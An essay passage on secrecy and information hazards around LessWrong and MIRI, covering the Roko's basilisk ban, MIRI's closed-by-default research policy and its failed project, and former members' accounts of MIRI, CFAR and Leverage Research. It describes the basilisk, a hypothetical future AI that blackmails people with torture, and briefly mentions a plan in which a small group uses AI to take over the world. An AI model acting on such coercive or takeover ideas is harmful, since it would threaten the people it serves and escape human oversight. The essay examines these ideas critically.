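A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the story to RationalWiki, a wiki that sceptics run to debunk pseudoscience. The editor told readers that LessWrong was suppressing an idea too horrible to know about, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." The evidence was Yudkowsky's own comments. LessWrong users who disagreed could not explain themselves on their own forum, so RationalWiki was the main source on the subject for several years.

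RationalWiki's page, *Roko's basilisk*, records that people at first called the basilisk "the Forbidden Post". A forum user named it after Roko in early 2011, building on an earlier comparison to David Langford's story "BLIT", in which an image kills whoever looks at it. Searches for the name took off in late 2012. RationalWiki also kept a copy of the deleted text. The anthropologist Beth Singler cites that copy in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, which treats the idea as a form of implicit religion.

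By June 2014 the story had reached MetaFilter, a link-sharing site. The post there, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), repeated a claim that some LessWrong users were trying to erase evidence of themselves so that no future AI could reconstruct them. It also reported that Yudkowsky thought the basilisk would not work but refused to explain why.

David Auerbach's article in Slate the following month, "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", brought the idea to a much larger audience, with a subtitle about why techno-futurists were "so freaked out". Auerbach correctly reported that Yudkowsky did not expect the basilisk to exist and had censored it because he thought the idea itself was dangerous. But he also wrote that "at least some of the LessWrong members" held all the beliefs needed to make it a threat. According to LessWrong's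 page, neither Slate nor anyone else offered evidence of this beyond the ban. That complaint is fair, though the ban also made evidence hard to collect, as the page acknowledges.

The webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk later that year. In a LessWrong thread about the strip, *Todays xkcd*, one participant thought that RationalWiki might have misrepresented the idea but that Yudkowsky could hardly complain after censoring discussion of it for years. By October 2015 the ban was over and LessWrong had published its own explanation, five years after RationalWiki's.

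By then, people were exaggerating the story as they retold it. Roko had mentioned one person with nightmares, but Slate reported that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given several users nightmares and driven them "to the point of breakdown". *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, an essay written after Yudkowsky's 2025 book on the danger of AI, repeats Slate's sentence. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* attributes Roko's remark about the nightmares to Yudkowsky, apparently because Yudkowsky had quoted it at the top of his reply.

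### Why the story stuck

Journalists were still writing about the basilisk in 2026. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* cites the ban in an attack on warnings about AI and mocks Yudkowsky for trying to bury an idea by loudly calling it an infohazard. It also likens people who profit from such warnings to cult leaders. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?*, from September 2026, calls the thought experiment "popular" among rationalists and effective altruists. Neither article mentions that Roko was arguing against building the AI, or that most of the forum rejected his argument.

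The ban on Roko's basilisk gave the press a story that was easier to retell than any research policy. A nonprofit that keeps its mathematics private gives a reporter very little to describe, whereas the basilisk story had a founder shouting in capitals, a forbidden text, and eternal torment for people who hear the message and fail to act on it. Anyone who already suspected a cult would recognize these elements. Because LessWrong's members were forbidden to discuss the basilisk, readers naturally took the leader's reaction for the group's belief.

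Some critics make a more careful argument. The essay that repeats Slate's line grants that some people worried about AI say they reject every version of the basilisk, but argues that the story still shows what powers rationalists attribute to a future superintelligence. RationalWiki similarly says that the forum's core members disown the conclusion but believe many of the premises. This is partly right. Yudkowsky did think blackmail across time was a serious subject, and the deletion would have made no sense if he had thought it was nonsense. But an unusual belief about decision theory is evidence of a cult only if members cannot reject it, and most of them seem to have rejected Roko's conclusion at once. One LessWrong reader wrote that the episode had cured him of idolizing Yudkowsky.

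### Was the moderator right?

Moderators routinely delete posts, and few people would object to removing one that gave someone nightmares and helped no one. Auerbach found it ironic that the idea threatened only people who already accepted Yudkowsky's thinking. But this supports Yudkowsky's case for the ban, because such people gathered on LessWrong. The site also had many clever readers who enjoyed repairing flawed arguments, so they might have fixed a flawed threat if it had stayed up.

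The worry that the basilisk could distress people had some basis. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a group known as the Zizians, had been preoccupied with it. She wrote that she came to believe unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. This is almost the reverse of Roko's threat. Such an idea can torment someone even if it is false, but it is unclear how often this happens. LessWrong's page quotes Gwern, a long-standing user, as saying that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously.

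Deleting the post can be defended on these grounds, but the ban on discussion is much harder to defend because it removed the objections along with the argument. A frightened reader who found the text on RationalWiki would learn that the most respected person on LessWrong had reacted with alarm, but could not ask on LessWrong why the argument failed. If the ban was meant to stop people from looking for worse versions of the argument, it backfired by leading far more people to look for them.

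Attempts to suppress information often draw attention to it. This is called the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. LessWrong's page cautions against drawing strong conclusions from one odd case, and successful quiet deletions go unnoticed. But when Yudkowsky deleted the post, he announced that it was dangerous and then withheld his reasons. The page quotes Nick Bostrom's advice that often "the best response is no response". Yudkowsky could have removed the post without comment, or left it up with a calm rebuttal.

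Yudkowsky also decided on the ban alone and set no date for reconsidering it. Roko had used Yudkowsky's decision theory to attack Yudkowsky's proposal for AI, so the deletion removed a criticism of his own work. Nothing suggests this was his motive, but a newcomer had no way to check. A moderator with no stake in the theory or the proposal would have been better placed to decide.

### Danger to the reader and danger to others

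The basilisk supposedly endangered the person who read about it, whereas the fission physicists feared what readers might do to other people. If only the reader is at risk, a warning may be enough, because she can decide whether to continue. A later LessWrong post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, advises anxious readers to stop and come back when they can think clearly. A warning on a bomb design would be useless, because the people most likely to misuse the design would be the most eager to keep reading.

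Yudkowsky's best argument for the deletion does not apply to research either. He said the basilisk had no upside for anyone, so its probability of being true was irrelevant. A finding about how AI systems work usually has some upside, if only because other researchers could build on it or correct it, so anyone deciding whether to withhold it has to estimate both the danger of publishing it and the loss from withholding it.

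The basilisk's failure also does not count against withholding such findings. Whether a training method would help a careless company build a more powerful system has nothing to do with blackmail from the future. The two are easy to confuse because people call both "infohazards". Yudkowsky later complained that the word had acquired mystical overtones, which his own ban had probably helped to create.

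## MIRI's research closed by default, from 2018

In November 2018 Nate Soares, then executive director of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, announced that it would keep most of its research private. He explained the decision at great length in a post that several colleagues helped to write, whereas Yudkowsky had given little explanation when he banned Roko's topic in 2010.

The new rule, which MIRI (2018) called "nondisclosed-by-default", applied to most results. MIRI would usually release one only if it expected a specific benefit for safety. Soares named no outside reviewer and set no date for reconsidering the rule. He wrote that he was trying to convey what he believed "but not necessarily why", so he did not expect the post to win over a sceptic.

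### What MIRI was working on

Soares thought that everybody, himself included, was still confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal. He called resolving such confusion "deconfusion", and described it as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten he could not make sense of the claim that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. He could make sense of it by twenty because later mathematicians had worked out coherent concepts and passed them on.

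MIRI had pursued deconfusion mainly through mathematics, much of which it published. One result, logical induction, is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In 2017 MIRI started a second line of work, in which programmers built software to test its theoretical ideas.

Soares was most excited about a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all modern AI systems by repeatedly adjusting a network's internal numbers in the direction that reduces its errors. Such systems can be very capable, but people have trouble working out what goes on inside them. MIRI hoped to find an equally widely applicable method that produced systems people could understand and direct. Outsiders learned of this goal and that the team wrote a lot of its code in the programming language Haskell, but MIRI kept the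 technical details to itself.

### Reasons for the rule

Most of the reasons Soares gave have little to do with dangerous information. MIRI was in a hurry because its leaders thought AI might cause a catastrophe before anybody knew how to control it, and explaining results took time away from research. He also doubted that MIRI's half-formed ideas were much use to anyone else. He compared them to the notes of Michael Faraday, who discovered much about electricity and magnetism by intuition and recorded it over hundreds of pages. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to condense them into a few equations. Soares also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and misunderstood what they were for.

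Another reason came from experiments with closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing said would get out, except perhaps after a slow review and with everybody's active support. Researchers reported that they thought more freely there. When they worked in public, they had shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and Soares feared that these included many of the insights MIRI needed. He added that people concentrate better when they aren't wondering how their work will look, though he did not consider this a major reason. The only evidence MIRI offered was its researchers' own reports, but the effect is easy to believe.

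Withholding a result also left MIRI free to release it later or show it only to groups it trusted. But Soares acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited, the less time others would have to build on the result, and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering it.

The remaining reason was the hazard itself, that an insight into how to align AI might also help somebody build a more powerful one.

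These reasons support different rules. Being in a hurry justifies not writing polished papers, but not refusing rough notes to a colleague who asks. The argument for closed rooms supports privacy while people are thinking, but a group can have that privacy and still publish by default once it has checked a result. Only the fear of advancing capabilities justifies withholding a finished result that others could use.

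In the same post, Soares said he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, a puzzle from MIRI's published research agenda. He said a paper would be out soon, or "at least, eventually", because he was not spending much time on papers. He did not suggest the solution was dangerous. Two years later, the solution was not among the public work MIRI highlighted. An outsider who had heard only that MIRI withheld research because of information hazards would have misunderstood why it was missing.

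### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

To explain the hazard, Soares contrasted two kinds of insight. The first resembles interval arithmetic, a way of tracking a computer's rounding errors. Suppose a program knows only that a number lies between 1.9 and 2.1. Its square lies between 3.61 and 4.41, and the program carries both bounds through every later step. This slows the calculation but guarantees a limit on the error. Nobody could use interval arithmetic to speed up the calculations inside a modern AI system. If MIRI's discoveries were like this, Soares wrote, it should distribute them as widely as possible.

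The second kind resembles probability theory, which was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. Knowing the theory does not enable anyone to write a program that recognizes cats, and an engineer can write one without thinking much about probability. An insight like this could look harmless for years before somebody built something powerful with it.

Soares did not think MIRI could tell in advance which kind of insight it would find, so he favoured caution and possibly very long delays. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but closing research by default withholds both kinds of insight, and it does the most damage when the insight is safe and useful. Delay helps only if MIRI learns in the meantime which kind it has. A small closed group will find that hard, because most people who could judge whether an idea would improve machine learning are outside the group.

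MIRI had worried like this before. Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who recalled that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it, although the result involved no practical engineering. MIRI did release the paper, which later helped it raise money.

Soares also conceded that the hazard mattered less if existing methods were close to producing human-level AI, because MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence other researchers. The most capable systems since 2018 have been neural networks trained by gradient descent, so this part of his case looks weaker in hindsight. But MIRI's staff disagreed in 2018 about how soon human-level AI would arrive, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it arrived soon.

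### First reactions

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first prominent group to stop openly publishing all of its findings, though MIRI continued to publish some. It called the move "the most extreme reaction we've seen yet" to worries about dangerous AI research. Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful if only because "it generates data for the community" about its consequences, though MIRI kept much of that data private.

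*On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to the announcement on LessWrong, where most commenters were sympathetic, though several had reservations. Ben Pace thought the rule sensible for people who needed to concentrate, and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on how three years of working alone had taught him to trust his own judgment. But Pace called the rule "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building the field. Another commenter, who knew the problem of self-censorship from biosecurity, agreed that it was a real drawback.

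Donald Hobson pointed out that MIRI had overlooked its own future staff. Someone who might join in five years would want to read its work now, to prepare and to find out whether they had the ability to do it. He suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe, since dedicated readers would cope without a formal paper. This would have dealt with the shortage of time without releasing anything MIRI thought dangerous. A doctoral student who posted as TurnTrout said it would be frustrating to spend a dissertation duplicating what MIRI already knew, though he understood the decision and thought it might be beneficial.

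Readers in the thread also offered the kind of criticism that the rule would make rarer. One noticed that MIRI used "optimization" both for finding the maximum of a function and for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences, and thought the two had little in common. Another, Charlie Steiner, doubted the search for an alternative to gradient descent. He argued that anything that can recognize pictures of cats will be complicated, whichever kind of model people choose. He had only a paragraph of general description, so he could not tell whether MIRI had an answer.

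### The exception for Evan Hubinger

MIRI allowed exceptions to the rule. When Evan Hubinger joined as a researcher after an internship at OpenAI, he announced that his own work would stay public by default. He and MIRI had agreed that his research agenda was a reasonable exception. He thought progress depended on working with other safety researchers and the wider machine-learning community, but he still intended to consider possible harms before publishing anything.

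One person replied to Hubinger that if everyone working on a programme thought it should obviously be public, it should be, without any bureaucracy. The same person said the rule was for researchers who felt uneasy about publishing and did not want to decide in a hurry, but warned that people in machine learning have strong incentives to publish and so are likely to declare their work obviously safe when the evidence doesn't justify it.

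Hubinger used the exception, and his public output in 2020 included a comparison of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. He was studying the kind of machine learning that companies used, while the secret project was trying to replace it. So MIRI was not simply withholding the work closest to commercial AI. The researchers' own views seem to have mattered a great deal, which is sensible as long as they disagree with one another often enough to catch mistakes.

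### The costs MIRI expected

Soares predicted that the rule would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and evaluate researchers, help colleagues elsewhere, get useful criticism and raise money. He also expected secrecy to cause some logistical problems and social friction. He planned to work on recruitment and was not very worried about slowing other people down. He wrote that the remaining costs would probably be "paid in full".

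Recruitment held up well at first. MIRI helped run workshops for computer scientists, some of whom it hired, and its staff was largest in 2020. But when the main secret project faltered that year, some people who had worked on it left, presumably with little they could show another employer. Nobody knows how many of Hobson's future researchers chose another subject because they could not read MIRI's work.

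The harm to other researchers is even harder to measure. MIRI counted only three other dedicated teams working on technical alignment in 2018, so a substantial part of a tiny field had made its research private by default. Since the main secret project failed, outsiders may have missed few discoveries, but they lost the chance to learn from the attempt.

By closing its research, MIRI stood to lose outside criticism. In 2019 two academic philosophers were able to examine functional decision theory, MIRI's account of rational choice, because MIRI had published it. A sympathetic reader thought that the philosophers' main objections were mistaken, but that they had shown convincingly that MIRI's researchers misunderstood some of the academic work they were attacking.

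A LessWrong commenter described the social friction when he warned a friend who was looking for work in the field not to accept secrets lightly. He said that people who hold secrets find it too much effort to talk to outsiders, for fear of letting something slip, and can't give the true reasons for their beliefs. Some former staff later complained of compartmentalization inside MIRI, a cost that Soares's list did not mention.

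MIRI's prediction about money was wrong, at least in the short run. Its spending rose from about $3.75 million in 2018 to more than $7.4 million in 2020. In December 2020 it decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser, partly because it had already received so much support, and it did not hold another until 2025.

### Donors who could not read the work

Much of MIRI's funding came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research with roots in effective altruism. In 2017 it had awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because one reviewer admired MIRI's published work on logical induction. It gave more after the closed-by-default policy took effect.

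Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), lists the February 2019 award as $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. The award for 2020 was $7,703,750, which MIRI (2020) announced as its largest grant to date. Together with what remained of the 2019 grant, it provided $4.38 million a year for two years, or about 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) dates the larger award to February 2020 and lists $6,243,750 of it as coming from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. A cryptocurrency entrepreneur was supposed to provide the rest, but other funders eventually did.

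On both pages, Open Philanthropy said briefly that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before, and that a committee's combined judgments had set the amount. It did not assess the unpublished research on either page or say whether anyone on the committee had read it. MIRI's staff reviewed both pages before publication. The committee may have known a great deal, but the public could not tell whether anyone independent of MIRI had examined the funded work.

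Smaller donors had no committee, but they could turn to a pseudonymous forum user who each year read what AI safety organizations had published and compared it with their budgets. He had found MIRI difficult to judge even before the rule. In 2017 MIRI directed him to technical posts on a research forum, and he gave it little credit for them until it wrote them up as papers. He warned that MIRI might do a lot of valuable work that outsiders could not evaluate.

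The reviewer accepted that secrecy might be necessary and did not want donors to push anyone into publishing something dangerous. But he did not think people should give money to an organization just because it said it was doing good. It might have produced nothing worth publishing, enjoy believing that it had exciting secrets, or have something to hide. MIRI's researchers were evidently intelligent, which suggested to him that they sincerely thought their work was important, but talented people have spent years in isolation on things that turned out to be pointless. He also worried that hiding the best research would make the field look unproductive to newcomers.

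Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that a group is doing good work or getting nowhere. If the group publishes freely, it might go a year without a notable result 20% of the time when its work is good and 90% of the time when it isn't. After such a year the donor should lower the chance that the work is good from 50% to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 18%.

If the group is closed by default, it might publish nothing notable 90% of the time when its work is good and 98% of the time when it isn't. The same silence then lowers the chance only to

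0.9 / (0.9 + 0.98) ≈ 48%.

A donor should not treat a closed group's silence as a sign of failure, but after paying for a year of its research, the donor has learned almost nothing. Most donors will then rely on the reputation of the people involved, which favours people they already know.

A researcher whom MIRI funded replied that donors could still judge an organization by its public output and treat the rest as overhead. By this standard, a group with a secret programme has to produce enough public work to justify its whole budget. The standard is fair, but MIRI warned in 2020 that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so a donor who liked the published papers was mostly paying for something else.

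Donors could also read MIRI's reports on its own progress. In December 2019, MIRI said it was making "steady progress" on the new research but was disappointed with the concrete results. The reviewer gave this little weight because he thought differences between such reports mostly reflected how much each organization tended to promote itself. Another forum user disagreed, arguing that a somewhat negative report is more believable than a cheerful one because the organization gains nothing by it. A year later, the forum user turned out to be closer to right.

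### The main project fails

In December 2020 MIRI (2020) announced that the project Soares had been most excited about, the search for an alternative to gradient descent, had "largely failed". Soares said neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the subject was inherently too difficult, or the theory was flawed. The work had also gone too slowly for people who believed they faced a deadline.

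MIRI deserves credit for announcing the failure, since no outsider could have exposed it. But the announcement gave other researchers very little to use. Another team should perhaps try again if MIRI had carried out a good idea badly, but nobody should if the theory was flawed. Soares himself did not know which was true, and the people who might have helped him find out could not see the code or the theory. Another group could spend three years repeating the same mistake without realizing it.

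MIRI still had some reason for discretion. Many of its staff, including Soares, had some hope for the underlying theory, and a few were trying to rescue the project. A method that doesn't help with alignment might also help someone build more powerful AI. But these reasons get weaker the more thoroughly an idea has failed. A short account of which experiments MIRI ran and what went wrong would probably have revealed much less than the method itself.

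It is harder to say whether openness would have revealed the failure sooner. Steiner raised a plausible doubt on the day of the announcement, and with more information he or someone else might have turned it into a decisive objection. People outside MIRI also had less invested in the project than its leaders did. In the terms of the unilateralist's curse, their errors were less correlated with the staff's.

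On the other hand, few outsiders had examined MIRI's work when it was open. One LessWrong user recalled that most of academia and industry had shown no interest, and that the alignment researchers who did engage, such as Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, mostly said they didn't see how it would succeed. A confident team can easily dismiss such doubts. He thought it unlikely that either of them could have proved that the newer work was doomed.

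MIRI's account of how it changed course also counts against the idea that it needed more outsiders. During the pandemic, many of its researchers moved into shared houses in fairly rural areas. MIRI reported that this gave them quicker feedback, more decisive experiments and more changes of direction, the largest of which was abandoning the programme begun in 2017. Greater isolation may have helped them notice the failure. But this is MIRI's own judgment of its working habits, and nobody can rerun the project in public to compare, so the evidence doesn't settle whether more outsiders would have helped.

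### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI spent the next two years looking for more promising plans while supporting its older research on a smaller scale. In 2023 it turned to persuading the public and governments. Announcing new leaders, MIRI (2023) said that technical research was "no longer our top priority", at least for the foreseeable future. Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, explained in 2024 that MIRI now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that politicians and the public had taken warnings about AI more seriously than it expected. MIRI began to campaign for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

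MIRI had said in 2018 that it was leaving outreach to others, but it later made outreach its main work. When Roko (2024) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum what MIRI was doing, a member of MIRI's communications team answered that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

The change makes the unpublished failure more important. Most of MIRI's argument for a halt is public and open to examination. But one premise is that technical research is progressing far too slowly, and part of the evidence for that is MIRI's own disappointing results. Because MIRI has not published that work, a government official could not check whether the failed project shows that alignment is hard or only that MIRI took the wrong approach.

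At the end of 2025, when MIRI was raising money again, a forum user asked it for a list of its recent outputs and budgets, and suspected that it had not published one for fear of information hazards. An employee, giving a personal view, replied that MIRI had adopted closed-by-default research years earlier for fear of speeding up AI, but that it had not published a list because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one in detail. Secrecy about research and reluctance to account for spending look much the same from outside, so people can easily mistake the second for the first.

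When asked which projects had succeeded, the same employee named MIRI's older mathematical research, much of which it had published, and its 2025 book on the danger of AI. The employee said a large, speculative research push "of 2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. These dates do not fit the project that Soares gave up on, which began in 2017 and had largely failed by December 2020. The employee probably meant that project and misremembered the dates, since MIRI has described no other effort of that size from those years. If there was a second project, MIRI kept its failure quiet for about four years.

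This account of published work succeeding and secret work failing is weak evidence that secrecy caused the failure. The employee judged the older research a success partly because its ideas had become basic to other people's discussions, and secret research can't succeed in that way, however good it is.

MIRI does not appear to have ever formally ended the rule. In December 2020, most of its other research was also still nondisclosed by default. MIRI later announced that it was moving money and people away from technical research, so the rule covered less and less work, but this shift did not release the results already covered. MIRI's researchers had no promise of eventual publication like the one Breit's committee gave scientists whose fission papers were withheld.

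## Former members' accounts of secrecy at MIRI and Leverage Research

In 2018, Soares listed the drawbacks of keeping MIRI's research private, mostly as they affected donors, recruits and colleagues elsewhere. Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) describes how secrecy harmed people inside the organization. Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, so her essay concerns the rules staff lived under before the public announcement. CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques at workshops and whose staff shared a social circle with MIRI's.

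Taylor wrote that she had kept quiet out of fear until Zoe Curzi published a critical account of Leverage Research, another nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area. She claimed that most of what people found objectionable at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

### The rule against asking

Taylor dates the change to 2017, when MIRI's leaders came to expect human-level AI much sooner. At a conference early that year, another attendee told her that a "short timelines bug" was going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that such AI would arrive in five to fifteen years. MIRI then became very secretive, and many of her colleagues worked on projects she learned almost nothing about.

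She says researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to discuss their work with an executive, who could connect people with similar projects.

According to Taylor, the pressure to keep quiet also covered opinions. People discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, saying that a real conversation about it among rationalists would make it arrive sooner. They also tried hard to convince her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI in the abstract, without describing any new algorithm. She later published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous it was.

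This is the weakest use of the hazard argument in her account. A new training method can help a company directly, but a forecast can do so only by changing what people fund or pay attention to. Taylor also thought human-level AI was probably not coming soon. The leaders' forecast was the main reason for the secrecy, so if staff can't publicly dispute the forecast, they can't publicly dispute the need for secrecy either. The forecasts she doubted look much less far-fetched now than they did in 2017, but the group still needed people to argue with it at the time, even if it turns out to be right.

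Some of the pressure to keep quiet was about protecting reputations. Taylor says executives discouraged her from revealing things that would harm the "brand" of MIRI and CFAR, and that people kept much of their discussion of possible corruption in effective altruist institutions off the internet for fear of bad publicity. A junior researcher used to keeping secrets for safety reasons may not notice when she is protecting someone's reputation instead.

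Nobody pressed her to sign a non-disclosure agreement, though she says MIRI had pressed members to sign one years earlier, during a legal dispute. She complained that the limits on speech were themselves hard to talk about because of those limits.

Taylor also describes a belief that a very small group, centred on Yudkowsky, had a unique chance to save the world. She doesn't think such beliefs are always wrong, since small groups have sometimes changed history, but she says this one made people more insular and less willing to learn from anyone else. She sensibly suggests comparing a supposedly great thinker's public output with what you have learned elsewhere, and following the citations to see where the ideas came from, though nobody can do this for work that stays secret.

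Her essay is less hostile than this summary may suggest. She did some of her best research at MIRI and doesn't regret choosing it over Google. She also rejects the idea that the main problem was being a "cult", because she thinks ordinary companies often damage their employees too.

### Replies to Taylor

Much of the essay concerns mental health problems, both Taylor's and other people's, which she attributes partly to the atmosphere around MIRI and CFAR. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger well known among rationalists, objected that she had left out the influence of a circle around a former head of MIRI, which he said taught a deep distrust of MIRI and of society in general. He wrote that most of the people affected had been involved with this circle or an offshoot of it.

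Alexander admitted that he lacked hard evidence for some of this. After talking to the man, who disagreed with him, he added an update. He and the man agreed that the problems had clustered in one part of the social network, and that the man might not have been a central member of it. Alexander still suspected that the man's ideas had spread through it. Taylor answered that crediting one person with so much power over people he had rarely or never spoken to resembled the beliefs about mental influence that rationalists were ridiculing Leverage for. She later said that the man was her friend, that she hadn't wanted people to single him out, and that this had probably made her write more like a lawyer.

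Alexander's objection is very relevant to what caused the distress, because people who already think an organization is corrupt may find an ordinary confidentiality rule sinister. But he did not dispute that the rule existed, and a rule against asking colleagues about their work can be bad for research even if it never harmed anyone's health.

Staff corrected other parts of the essay. Taylor had described a plan in which a small group would use AI to take over the world. Soares clarified that the group did not have to be MIRI and that the plan was only an example. Salamon, who had led CFAR, qualified a claim about how drastically people there were expected to change themselves. Taylor added both clarifications to her text, but none of the corrections she added retracted what she had said about asking colleagues.

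A former CFAR employee who had run its main workshops responded point by point to a harsher, pseudonymous account of CFAR. He found some of it believable, some of it unlike his experience, and one claim false. He said nobody had ever tried to get him to sign a non-disclosure agreement. But when a reader suggested that people might have hidden things from him, he agreed that this had happened in another case. A man in the community had behaved well in front of him, and others never mentioned the man's misconduct because they assumed he already knew. Senior people who say they saw nothing may therefore be sincere, but their accounts are weak evidence that nothing happened.

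Taylor's follow-up in December 2021 was about 13,000 words long and was received less favorably. After checking that she didn't mind a critical reply from her former employer, Soares wrote that many of her claims seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". Another critic asked her to separate what people had said from what she had taken them to mean. Taylor admitted getting one fact wrong and said that nobody's memory of events that old was perfect, but complained that readers cared more about her rhetoric than her subject.

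The critics had a point, since inferring someone's motives is different from observing them. But secrecy was partly to blame for the confusion. Taylor distinctly remembered hearing one disputed policy handed down from the top at a meeting, but acknowledged that not everyone remembered it. Nobody can look up what someone said at a staff meeting in 2017 the way they can look up MIRI's November 2018 announcement.

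In the same discussion, Taylor said she did not believe that MIRI's private research was as good as its earlier public work. A year earlier, MIRI had reported that its main secret project had failed, which supports her view. But she had left before most of the private research was done and, like other outsiders, could not read it.

### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders led Leverage Research, whose members lived and worked in shared houses, first in Brooklyn and later in Oakland. They wanted to improve the world by finding out how people could become far more capable. The original organization, usually called Leverage 1.0, broke up in 2019.

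In 2021 an anonymous post, *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, collected facts that people in the group's social circle knew but nobody had put together in public. It explained that Anders was now seeking money in a new field. Potential funders there would not have known these facts. A group can be opaque to outsiders without any formal secrets, because everyone who knows the facts assumes they are common knowledge.

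Curzi's account, *My Experience with Leverage Research*, followed on 13 October, according to the EA Forum's page on Leverage. As Taylor summarizes it, Curzi wrote that people who left signed an unofficial non-disclosure agreement not to speak badly of the organization. Curzi also wrote that it took her years to trust her own judgment again. In passages that Taylor quotes, Curzi describes trainers who did intimate psychological work on people they also lived with or whose funding they decided. Someone in that position who complained could have lost their home, income and friends at once, so a written agreement may have added little to the pressure to stay silent.

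In the comments on *Zoe Curzi’s Experience with Leverage Research*, someone who had visited Leverage for a couple of months in 2014 confirmed much of what Curzi said and found the rest plausible, but had not come across a non-disclosure agreement. That isn't surprising for a short visit five years before the breakup. The visitor had stayed anonymous for years to avoid trouble with friends who were more deeply involved. After starting to comment, the visitor received an email saying that Anders had already guessed who had written an anonymous 2018 post.

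A former employee thought the information policy was milder than the confidentiality agreements they had signed at ordinary companies. It allowed personal blogs, and staff could share research and training techniques piecemeal without approval. This does not contradict Curzi's account, because the policy applied to current staff and Curzi described a promise made on leaving.

Leverage later shared the arrangement that members had made about information when the original group dissolved. According to a commenter, Leverage said it had meant people to enforce the arrangement socially more than legally. Although it sounds gentler, a social promise can be harder to escape than a contract, because only the other people involved can tell you what it forbids. With a contract, a lawyer can tell you that and whether a court would uphold it. The same commenter had once broken a private promise in order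 to ask an outsider whether what was happening at Leverage seemed normal. The commenter shared only a few sentences of detail, and permanently lost a friend over it.

Non-disclosure agreements can also discourage people who never signed them from speaking out. Another commenter had many bad experiences with Leverage between 2015 and 2017 but had never written about them, partly because of non-disclosure agreements and legal threats, which the commenter attributed to both Leverage and the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations. Nobody had threatened the commenter, but they worried about causing legal trouble for others.

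### How the two groups answered

Leverage's official reply to the anonymous post defended the reason for its secrecy, comparing the possible misuse of psychological research to that of nuclear physics. From 2012 to 2016, staff needed permission to publish anything lengthy online, and an approval team granted most requests. Leverage's executive director could not recall the team ever refusing permission for ordinary personal writing. In 2016, Leverage gave staff blanket permission to publish long pieces unrelated to their work there. Leverage conceded that the policy had made everyday conversation with outsiders harder than intended.

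This level of detail is useful, and an outsider can at least argue with it. But a high approval rate is a poor measure of how much a policy suppresses, because people who expect a refusal don't ask. The assurance about personal writing also doesn't help if the worry is that the policy suppresses criticism of the organization.

Leverage invited anyone who had been hurt to email it. A reader replied that those people might expect Leverage to use their information to defend itself, and asked Leverage to release them from their agreements or publish the text of the agreements. Others suggested a mediator or a contact person at another organization. Someone objected to the contact person because she had once forwarded a confidential draft by mistake, for which she apologized.

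A former employee of both MIRI and CFAR, who had never been core staff at either, thought that Leverage had done wider harm, and harm of a different kind. The same person said that MIRI and CFAR people online were trying to work out what had happened, while Leverage employees were managing their reputation. The contrast is real but slightly oversimplified. Soares and others answered in their own names and disagreed with one another, and LessWrong's moderators, with Taylor's consent, tried a voting system on her follow-up that separated a comment's quality from whether readers agreed with it. But MIRI and CFAR staff were among friends on LessWrong, and someone sympathetic to Leverage argued that nobody accused of belonging to a cult will come and speak to the accusers.

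The same former employee complained that Taylor's essay had drawn three times as many comments as Curzi's and diverted attention from the worse case. More people had dealt with MIRI and CFAR, and they found those groups easier to discuss. The amount of public criticism is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a group does, and may well make the more closed group look better.

Leverage had changed a good deal by then. It says it reorganized after the breakup to learn from what had gone wrong, with clearer reporting lines, a separation between work and personal life, and much more public communication. Ten days after Curzi's account appeared, Anders talked with Salamon, and LessWrong later published a transcript. Leverage's former head of operations published a long defence of the project in December.

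A later article by Lydia Laurenson, *The Inside Story of Leverage Research*, gave a more detailed history. Oliver Habryka, who had interned at Leverage, thought it was almost all literally true but mostly emphasized the wrong things. Readers who weren't there have no good way to tell whether he is right.

### What compartmentalization does to dissent

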